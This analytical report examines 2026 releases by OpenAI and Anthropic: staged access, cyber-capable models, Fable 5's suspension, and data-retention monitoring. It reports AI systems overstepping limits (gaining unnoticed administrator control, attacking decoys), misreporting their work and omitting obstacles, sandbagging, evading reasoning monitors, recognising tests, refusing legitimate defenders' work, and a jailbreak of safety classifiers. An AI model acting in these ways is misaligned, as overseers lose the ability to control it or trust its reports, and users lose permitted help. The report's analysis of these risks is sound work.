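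Astra also resists prompt injection much better than the previous model, which matters to any company whose agents read outside documents. In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for the previous model, so the share that succeeded fell from about one in 27 to about one in 480. Real attackers may write better injections than those in the tests.

OpenAI checked whether Astra would repeat the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack by giving it the hardest tasks from the same cybersecurity test and adding honeypots, decoy targets that a model could attack instead of solving its task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the system card to explain how this test related to Astra's training and to add that an absence of observed failures does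 not establish reliability in other settings. This caution was needed because Astra recognised tests much more often than its predecessor had.

The main backup is a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions whenever a customer's agent uses tools, and stops anything that looks unauthorised. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. When researchers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. It could also deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, which is worrying for a framework that bases safeguards on measured ability. OpenAI says its evidence comes largely from such adversarial tests, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall.

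Yeni Şafak reports that an experimental version of Astra gained administrator-level control over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure during internal testing, and that staff did not immediately notice. Altman told reporters that Astra had gone through a voluntary White House review and that officials had not asked for changes to its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also evaluated Astra's alignment and how well monitors could follow its reasoning.

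### Why defenders went first, and what they could not do

Anyone who can find a flaw can repair it or exploit it. If defenders get a powerful model before attackers do, they have time to repair the flaws it finds. Vetting also gives OpenAI a known organisation to hold responsible for each account. Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model to selected organisations earlier in the year for similar reasons.

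Daybreak already had two tiers when Astra arrived. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that Daybreak Blue gave approved customers GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber safeguards. Daybreak Red gave them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model for confirming that attacks work and for more advanced research. Companies such as IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike could build the models into security services for their clients. OpenAI argued that these firms could help many more organisations confirm which flaws matter and fix them.

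The strongest objection comes from defenders. According to Axios, many were facing high refusal rates across frontier models. Repairing a flaw often requires proof that it is exploitable, which the general version of Astra refuses to write. An independent researcher without Daybreak access could use Astra to review code but not to show a sceptical software company that a flaw is dangerous.

ANI's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that even with Daybreak Blue access, Astra refused every task in RemoteExploitBench, a test of attacks on business software. Some of OpenAI's approved defenders therefore still could not use a function that attackers would want. OpenAI accepted that it would cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended. That is defensible for a first Critical model, but much of the friction fell on legitimate researchers.

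Ordinary paying customers have a weaker complaint. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that on 1 September OpenAI declined to give a date for general release. Companies therefore could not plan for it. But once the release began, customers waited only days, and they still had GPT-5.6 Sol in the meantime.

### GPT-6 Cyber, the narrowest tier

On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised security model that it also rated Critical. Selected Daybreak Red customers got access first, and the rest of the tier was to follow in the coming weeks, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. The same day, OpenAI opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber to every Red customer. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, attributes the small first group for GPT-6 Cyber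 to concern that malicious users could use the model to make cyberattacks much more powerful.

The results show why there was concern. GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the RemoteExploitBench tasks that Astra had refused under Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. It also reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, and built working attacks for 948 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166 with the same testing system.

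Of those 948 Linux flaws, 588 were previously unknown. When OpenAI announced the model, it had disclosed 304 critical findings to Linux maintainers, with proposed repairs, and was still working on other fixes. Early access for defenders only helps if repairs reach users before attackers find the same flaws. Defenders lose that head start when a model finds flaws faster than volunteers and companies can fix them.

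In tests without additional deployment instructions, GPT-6 Cyber kept to the systems it had permission to test 99.93% of the time, compared with 94.49% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. Violations fell from about one test in 18 to about one in 1,400. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* also lists continuous monitoring, special oversight of work on critical infrastructure, and a rule that high-risk tools accept connections only from approved network addresses.

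In an early test, Dragos, a company that protects industrial equipment, ran cyber-permissive Daybreak Red models in a mock power plant. GPT-6 Cyber found two previously unknown flaws in engineering software that could expose the settings that decide when a circuit breaker trips. OpenAI says it refined its safeguards after the testing. Staged release worked as intended here, because a specialist found the danger in a laboratory, where no real power supply was at risk.

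### What OpenAI could learn in a few days

The gap between Astra's release to its first customers and to the wider groups was too short for most lessons of that kind, but long enough to reveal frequent faults. By the $3/p$ rule, a fault that occurs in one task in 10,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 30,000 tasks. Two hundred organisations each running 50 tasks a day would reach that number in three days.

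A few days are also enough to find outages and false alarms, because customers will complain at once if their work stops. OpenAI expected its safeguards to interrupt legitimate work and planned to keep adjusting them, so even a short first stage was useful for finding those interruptions. But customers may take weeks to find an error in a finished report or an unwanted change in a database. GPT-4o's flattery became obvious over a weekend, but the milder form lasted for months.

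The choice of customers also limits what can be learned from the first stage. Security companies are good at finding jailbreaks and judging whether an attack is real, but their experience reveals little about how an accounting firm or a hospital will use an agent. The first stage also excluded, by design, the people most likely to misuse Astra.

OpenAI announced on the first day that the wider groups would get access within days. It could presumably have stopped the rollout if something went badly wrong, but it did not say what results it needed from the first customers before giving the next group access. The first stage looks more like a brief precaution than a test that Astra had to pass. OpenAI learned more before the launch than during this stage, and says that its staff's use of Astra shaped the safeguards for customers, including the monitor.

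Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling Astra a "generational leap". By Trager's argument about large changes between models, such a leap would call for longer stages, which made the short interval harder to justify.

### The update OpenAI withheld

In late September OpenAI announced that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to users.

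These two faults are worse together. If an agent exceeds its permissions but reports this honestly, the customer can undo the damage or tighten the agent's access. If the agent also gives a misleading account, the customer may not know there is anything to undo.

OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 although it knew that the model went beyond users' intentions in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did, but it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of a similar weakness. OpenAI's standards may have risen after the Hugging Face attack, or GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much worse than GPT-5.6. The quoted explanation contains no figures to show which.

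Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra was also easier than withdrawing a released model, because customers kept GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI later released two smaller models in the 6.1 series, Sol and Terra. On 29 September it added an appendix to GPT-6 Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on that model. OpenAI was therefore giving the existing model more opportunity to act unsupervised while withholding an update that was poor at staying within limits.

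### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, together with GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model for everyday work. Most of the changes OpenAI described were to its controls. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), the company had evaluated Astra's behaviour before expanding internal use, improved the isolation of its research environments, and built Control Room, a central system that monitors models' tasks and can stop them. It also made the models refuse more high-risk security requests by default.

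The problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, however, had been the model's own behaviour. OpenAI's published results on GPT-6.2 Astra's behaviour, reported by Infobae and in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, are mixed.

| Measure | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Running an attacker's code through recent V8 and Chrome flaws | Succeeded in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% |
| Most alignment tests, especially of agents' work | Similar |
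| Telling users about obstacles it met | Omitted them more often |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Weaker in early tests, after which OpenAI adjusted its refusals |
| Recognising that it was being tested | More signs of it |
| Evading monitors that read its reasoning | Better in some tests |
| Usefulness for permitted security work | Lower |

OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it reported its work to users. It then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which may be a large improvement on the withheld version but was worse than September's GPT-6 Astra at one part of this reporting. Customers were moving from GPT-6 Astra, so for them reporting had become less reliable. OpenAI says it is investigating the cause of the omissions. A business can reduce the risk by checking an agent's logs and results instead of relying on its summary.

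Mowshowitz argues that similar alignment scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because more capable models face harder situations and recognise more tests. The table supports at least the claim that they recognise more tests. OpenAI's own results on biological tests showed little progress, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects this is because the model recognised some of the tests and underperformed on them, deliberately or not. That is possible, but the two evaluations could also have measured different skills.

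GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released to the public with a High rating for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to help build better AI. OpenAI warns that such a model could alter test results or introduce flaws into research software. These changes might look like ordinary work and pass human review, and later models would then depend on them.

OpenAI gave Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users access to this release at the same time, instead of staging it by customer group as it had in September. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that both models reached ChatGPT Work (OpenAI's product for professional tasks), Codex and the API on the same day. Only sensitive functions remained restricted. At launch, OpenAI planned to reduce cybersecurity refusals only for customers separately approved for Daybreak Red, so defenders with only Blue access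 did not get this reduction.

Restricting functions makes sense when the main danger is a malicious user who wants a particular kind of help, but it does little about a fault that every user encounters, such as an agent that leaves problems out of its report. Lower prices will probably lead to more use, and a fault that occurs at the same rate will then affect more people. GPT-6.2 Astra costs developers 20% less than GPT-6 Astra, and Sol, which costs a quarter as much as GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 50.5% of attempts on the browser test.

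Some customers had tried the models before release. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, reports that early testers complained that the models got stuck in unproductive loops, declared tasks finished too soon, and gave confusing answers. OpenAI accepted that the experience could improve, but believed that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. If so, the complaints may have been out of date by launch, but those testers had never tried the version that customers received.

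## Claude Fable 5: a model suspended three days after launch

By April 2026, five months before OpenAI released Astra, Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking abilities it was unwilling to offer to the public. It gave the model to selected organisations instead. In June it released a successor, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with filters meant to stop dangerous use. Three days later, a US government order led Anthropic to switch Fable 5 off for all its customers. Anthropic restored their access on 1 July, with stricter filters.

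### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April to give defenders of important software a head start over attackers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

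The partners soon found flaws faster than they could be repaired. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 flaws it rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They found that 90.6% were real but confirmed the high or critical rating for only 62.4%. The projects' maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked it to slow down.

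Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the ledger in which Anthropic records the flaws it discloses and found that repairs were still far behind after nearly five months. Of 26,153 findings, the ledger marked 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. The share fixed, 0.8%, understates the maintainers' progress, because Anthropic had not yet reported most of the findings to anyone. Maintainers had fixed about 9% of the flaws listed as reported to them. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but anyone can check his figures against the ledger.

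In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do and objected that Anthropic withholds the details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, since publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, but without them outsiders can't check most of the results. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated multi-step attacks, which is some evidence against Schneier's first claim.

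### One model, two sets of safeguards

On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) states that a general release would need safeguards that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 and called its safeguards "robust enough for a general release". Testers had spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards in the weeks before launch, so they must have existed in some form on 2 June. Because the newest Glasswing partners had to pass a security check before getting access, they had at most a few days' head start over the public, which would matter only if the safeguards failed.

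Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both launched on 9 June, use the same underlying model. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5 has classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When one detects such a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. Mythos 5 runs without the cybersecurity classifiers, and at first only Glasswing partners could use it. Anthropic also planned to give some biology researchers a version of Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry classifiers.

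The classifiers are therefore all that separates general customers' access from that of selected customers, and anyone who got past all of them would in effect be using Mythos 5. Participants in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that opens up a wide range of forbidden uses. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test, and Anthropic said complete resistance was probably impossible.

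To make up for this, Anthropic set the classifiers to catch some requests it knew were probably harmless. It said they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and told Fortune it would improve them after launch (*Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*, 2026). An individual customer's rate could be very different from the average. An accounting firm might never trigger the classifiers, whereas a drug company would have most of its biology and chemistry questions answered by Opus 4.8.

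### The order of 12 June

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or giving access to any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

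The order led to a total shutdown because it applied by nationality rather than location, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. US export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as an export to that person's country. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but not the user's citizenship. Business accounts are even harder to check, because one company's software may send requests on behalf of thousands of people. The order also took effect at once, and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic could perhaps have kept the models running for customers it had verified.

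*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Dawn, 2026) reports that Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. The immediate trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. He said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

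Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known. It later tested eight other models, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, and reported that all of them could produce the same exploit code. It argued that no developer could release a new frontier model if the government applied this standard to everyone.

Comparing Fable 5 with weaker models was the right test, because a bypass adds little danger if it only gives people what they can already get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the test itself, and it covered only the examples in Amazon's report, not what the same technique might achieve against harder targets. In its first statement, the company also mentioned only the finding of flaws, and it did not describe the exploit code until 30 June.

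The government's evidence is even harder to assess. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks". According to S&P Global (2026), he said such assessments were the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic says CAISI's researchers have tested both the original and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI may have thought differently in June or learned more since. Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said the rules did not require them to.

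The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had long advised companies that using software remotely is not an export. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never gets the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the counterargument weak that a competitor could extract the model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions. Under the export rules, giving a compiled program to a foreign national in the United States is not an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

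### The return on 1 July

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, for a list of trusted partners. The list covered more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The government knew who these users were, so it had less need to rely on the classifiers. Four days later it withdrew the controls on both models.

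| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released to all customers | Released to Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Approved for listed US organisations |
| 30 June | Export controls lifted | Export controls lifted |
| 1 July | Back on Anthropic's own services, with cloud resellers to follow | Back for approved US organisations, with talks continuing on wider access |

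Fable 5 was available for three days, then unavailable for between 18 and 19. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced an additional classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and sent these to Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users complained of tighter limits on coding and blocked questions about basic biology.

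Anthropic itself said the technique had exposed nothing dangerous, so the new classifier added very little safety while making the model less useful, though it did help to end the suspension. The change mostly hurt customers whose ordinary programming work now went to a weaker model.

Anthropic also promised the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) says that the company agreed to report malicious activity, and that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if it broke its commitments. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system for developers to show models to the government before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if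 they did not follow it.

Developers and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale with four criteria: how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion and probably on the second. It might score high on the third, since it seems to have needed little more than an ordinary-sounding request. Such a scale would at least have shown more precisely where the two sides disagreed.

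### What customers lost, and what a substitute changes

Companies lost access to the model however they had bought it. GitHub (2026) added Fable 5 to its Copilot coding assistant on launch day and removed it on 12 June. Amazon revoked access in all regions at Anthropic's request, according to a copy of its notice on IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Buying through a reseller did not protect customers, because the order bound Anthropic regardless of who held the customer's contract. Older Claude models kept working everywhere.

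Some companies built on Fable 5 in those three days. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion, a US company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. In its complaint, summarised in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion called the model "integral to building and operating its platform". Legion lost access even though it had no part in the Amazon report or the dispute over it.

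A customer can switch to another model in minutes, but may take much longer to find out what the switch has changed. A company tests a workflow with a particular model, including how it formats results, when it asks for help and which tools it calls. A substitute may format results in a way that breaks another program, or skip a check that the old model made without being told to. Anthropic says that Fable 5's lead over its other models grows with the length and complexity of the task, so a substitute is likely to fall furthest short on the long, complex tasks for which customers chose Fable 5.

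Small differences also accumulate over a long task. Suppose a workflow has 20 independent steps, all of which must succeed. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the workflow about 82% of the time, while a substitute that is right 97% of the time completes it about 54% of the time. A short trial of single steps would probably not reveal the difference.

Customers also need a fallback when Fable 5 is available, because its classifiers can block a request at any time. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, explains that a blocked request returns a normal success code, with a field in the response indicating that the model refused. The refusal can also come after the model has written part of its answer. Software that checks only for errors may therefore pass an empty or incomplete result to the next step. AWS advises customers to treat refusals as a "primary response path" and warns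 that Fable 5 refuses materially more often than earlier Claude models.

Replaying past requests, as in OpenAI's deployment simulation, can test a fallback model as well as a new one. The sample should include requests that the classifiers block and long tasks in which the model changes halfway, since a workflow that works with either model may still fail during the switch. A model also needs testing when it returns. In *利用再開された「Claude Fable 5」をAmazon Bedrockで検証してみた*, the Japanese reseller Classmethod tried the restored Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock and got an answer through one route but not through two others.

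### Retirements and silent faults

Scheduled retirements also force customers to change models, but with notice and a suggested replacement. On 31 March, GitHub (2026) announced that it would remove Claude Sonnet 4 from Copilot on 1 May, which it later postponed to 6 May. It recommended Sonnet 4.6 instead. On 31 July, GitHub (2026) announced that it would remove Sonnet 4.6 on 1 September for all but some individual subscribers, and recommended Sonnet 5.

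A team that followed this advice had to change models twice in less than four months. Sonnet 4.6 was also among the models GitHub listed as unaffected when it suspended Fable 5, so a company that chose it as an emergency substitute in June needed another by September. GitHub also warned business customers that an administrator might have to enable the replacement before they could use it. A company that discovers this during an emergency may lose hours waiting for internal approval.

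A month's notice is enough time to rerun a good set of tests, but probably not to write one. A customer that already has tests can treat a model's retirement as routine maintenance, and can use the same tests if a model suddenly becomes unavailable.

Drops in a model's quality are harder to handle because nobody announces them. In September 2025, Anthropic published a postmortem of three infrastructure bugs that had degraded some of Claude's answers in August and early September. One bug sent requests to servers configured for a different kind of work. The model had not changed, so customers that stayed on one version for safety could still receive worse answers. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, and its privacy controls made it harder for engineers to examine the affected conversations.

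Outright errors are easier to notice than a decline in answer quality. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) reports that on 16 July, requests to Fable 5 failed more often than usual for about four and a half hours because of a problem at GitHub's model provider. The error rate averaged 1.4% and peaked at 30.85%. Users could avoid the errors by choosing another model. A customer whose answers get worse without such errors will switch only if it regularly checks results against known correct ones.

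### Dependence on one supplier

In June, a fallback model from the same developer was enough, because the order did not affect Opus 4.8. Such a fallback would not have helped the US Defense Department's suppliers in February, when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the department and its partners could no longer use any Anthropic product. To protect against that kind of loss, a company needs a model from a second developer and has to maintain a second set of prompts, contracts and tests.

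OpenAI, another American developer, may be under the same government pressure. On 26 June, it limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Customers abroad had particular reason to worry because the order had singled out foreign nationals. Lawfare describes a loss of trust among users around the world and notes that Sakana, a Japanese AI company, advertised its model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

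Palantir, a US defence contractor, advised its customers to use models with downloadable weights, which no supplier or government can recall. But the developer cannot repair a customer's copy either, so the customer would have to monitor it and build its own defences against techniques like the one Amazon found.

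## Who keeps the logs: Anthropic's data retention rule and its business customers

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it made 30 days of storage compulsory for all of the model's prompts and answers, even for companies that had zero data retention. It wanted these records because some misuse is visible only across many sessions and accounts. But many banks, law firms and health companies have duties that limit who may hold or read such records. On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers store the records themselves and has Anthropic's software check them there.

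### The 30-day rule

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) applies the rule to Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5, and to later models of similar ability. Consumers saw no change because Anthropic already stored their conversations. A company with zero data retention had to turn on storage for each workspace (a section of its account) where it wanted to use Fable 5. Its other workspaces kept the old terms. Customers on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud also had to allow storage, but their records stayed with the cloud provider.

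Even under zero data retention agreements, Anthropic could keep inputs and outputs to comply with the law or combat misuse, and it kept the results of its safety classifiers. Under the new rule, Anthropic stored all inputs and outputs and deleted them after 30 days, unless its automated systems had flagged them or the law required it to keep them longer. A small group of approved reviewers could read flagged conversations, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that Anthropic could keep flagged content for up to two years.

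Because of Fable 5's suspension in June, businesses worked under the rule for only about nine weeks before Anthropic announced the alternative.

### What a month of records can reveal

Suppose a bank's loans team has a key, a code that identifies its software to Claude. The software sends about 400 requests each working day, always in office hours, for summaries of loan documents. A thief copies the key and uses it at three in the morning to send 40 requests for help understanding a company network's settings. Network engineers ask such questions all the time, so nothing in any single request would justify blocking it. But in the previous month the key was used for about 8,800 requests, none of them at night and none about networks. Software that can compare the 40 requests with that month's will flag them at once.

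Anthropic reports that thieves have misused business customers' credentials in this way. It also gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. Agents can spread an attack out further. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one agent delegated attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

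The case for keeping records is strong, but it does not show that Anthropic needed to keep the full text for a month. In the bank's case, the time and number of requests would have revealed the thief, and Anthropic could have stored those without the prompts. The text is more useful for finding a pattern that nobody thought to record in advance, or for deciding whether the 40 requests came from a thief or from an engineer dealing with an outage. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, who points out that a system cannot detect behaviour over time without storing some information. It is less clear how much it has to store. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic argued for storage over "a meaningful period of time" but never specifically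 for 30 days.

### Why regulated businesses objected

A company that lets a supplier hold sensitive data may have to notify its own customers, rewrite contracts, and satisfy internal rules on storage and auditing. According to *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, most of the businesses Anthropic consulted understood the security argument, but many had difficulty using models that came with data retention.

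Human review by Anthropic was a separate problem because strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. A bank or law firm has staff who are trained and cleared to read such material, but Anthropic's reviewers are not among them, however careful they are.

Some customers may also have feared that their records would be used to train a future model, since models can sometimes reproduce parts of their training data. Anthropic can monitor records for misuse without training on them. It wrote that it "has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and never will". According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, the company had also said in June that it would use the retained records only for safety. Outsiders cannot easily verify these promises, but Anthropic earns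 most of its revenue from businesses and would risk losing those customers if it broke its word.

DeepLearning.AI reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5. Because of the data retention rule, which was meant to make the model safer, the ARC Prize Foundation also declined to run its independent, verified tests of the model. The foundation, which tests AI reasoning, did not want to expose its private questions.

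Anthropic had expected its data retention policy to "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to a company report quoted in Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. The report added that the policy could hurt the business if competitors did not follow. OpenAI announced in August that it would keep offering zero data retention on its most capable models.

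### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

If the bank in the example adopted the system with all its options, the stolen key would lead to the following steps.

1. Claude answers the thief's requests as before. The prompts and answers go into storage in the bank's own cloud account. Anthropic says that neither it nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer.
2. The bank encrypts the records with its own keys, decides who may open them, and keeps the audit log.
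3. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of this traffic. It looks for signs of stolen credentials, attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and agents acting beyond their users' intentions. On Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, the cloud provider runs the software.
4. The software flags the night-time requests and creates an alert for the bank's security team. The alert contains no prompts or answers. Anthropic calls it a Safety Case, though it is not a safety case in the usual sense.
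5. The bank's staff look up the 40 requests, ask the loans team about them, and cancel the key.

Anthropic also receives an alert, according to Metz, but cannot open the related records. She reports that the software does "occasional 15-minute scans". Anthropic did not say in September how long the rolling window was. The length matters because a thief might try to avoid detection by sending three requests a day during office hours.

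Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are each optional. A company that does not choose automated review presumably remains under the June rules, which allow approved Anthropic staff to read flagged conversations. Storage for 30 days is still compulsory for Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic does not charge for the system, but a customer that stores its own records pays its cloud provider for the storage.

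Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims that the system gives customers "complete privacy", the same as zero data retention. That is too strong, because only the amount of data Anthropic itself keeps is zero. The system requires a month of records, which zero data retention did not, and Anthropic's software reads them.

Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with ordinary zero data retention. For these customers, Anthropic therefore went almost twelve weeks without the cross-session records it had called necessary for effective detection. It may have accepted the gap because it knew these organisations, although large, well-known companies are also attractive targets for credential theft. Commercial pressure is at least as plausible an explanation. In late October, the June rule still applied to organisations that had not been notified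 of the exemption.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards was in public beta by December 2026. Anthropic planned to begin the rollout on 23 November. On 25 November, Help Net Security listed the Claude Platform, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud among the supported services, with Microsoft Foundry still to come. Customers must meet Anthropic's eligibility conditions.

### OpenAI's arrangement

On 19 August, 13 days before Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI previewed a similar system called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing checks for these customers looked at one interaction at a time. The new system analyses related interactions together, including cases where an agent carries on after a user has told it to stop.

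| | Anthropic's June rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all options | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the records are | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | In the customer's cloud account | On the customer's infrastructure, or encrypted on OpenAI's |
| Who holds the keys | The customer, if eligible and if it chooses to | The customer | The customer, when OpenAI stores the records |
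| What the developer's staff can see | Flagged conversations, through a controlled process | An alert without the content | The category and severity of an alert |
| Who reviews the content | Approved Anthropic staff | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |
| Stage reached | In force from 9 June, with exemptions since September | Public beta in November | Preview in August, with rollout planned from September |

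Gogia said in August that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the supplier to hold the alert. Anthropic has since moved to much the same position as OpenAI.

OpenAI's offer also has limits. Diario TI's *OpenAI busca detectar riesgos entre sesiones sin exponer el contenido empresarial* (2026) reports that zero data retention requires OpenAI's approval and does not work with every feature. Without it, OpenAI normally keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can include customer content, for up to 30 days. The company also reserves the right to exclude particular models in specific cases. Even with zero data retention, it keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material so it can review and report them.

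OpenAI can use an alert to decide whether to act against a customer. To appeal, the customer can share the relevant records, but it may have wanted to keep those private. A law firm might need its client's consent to share them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that OpenAI had given few details about how it would handle false alarms.

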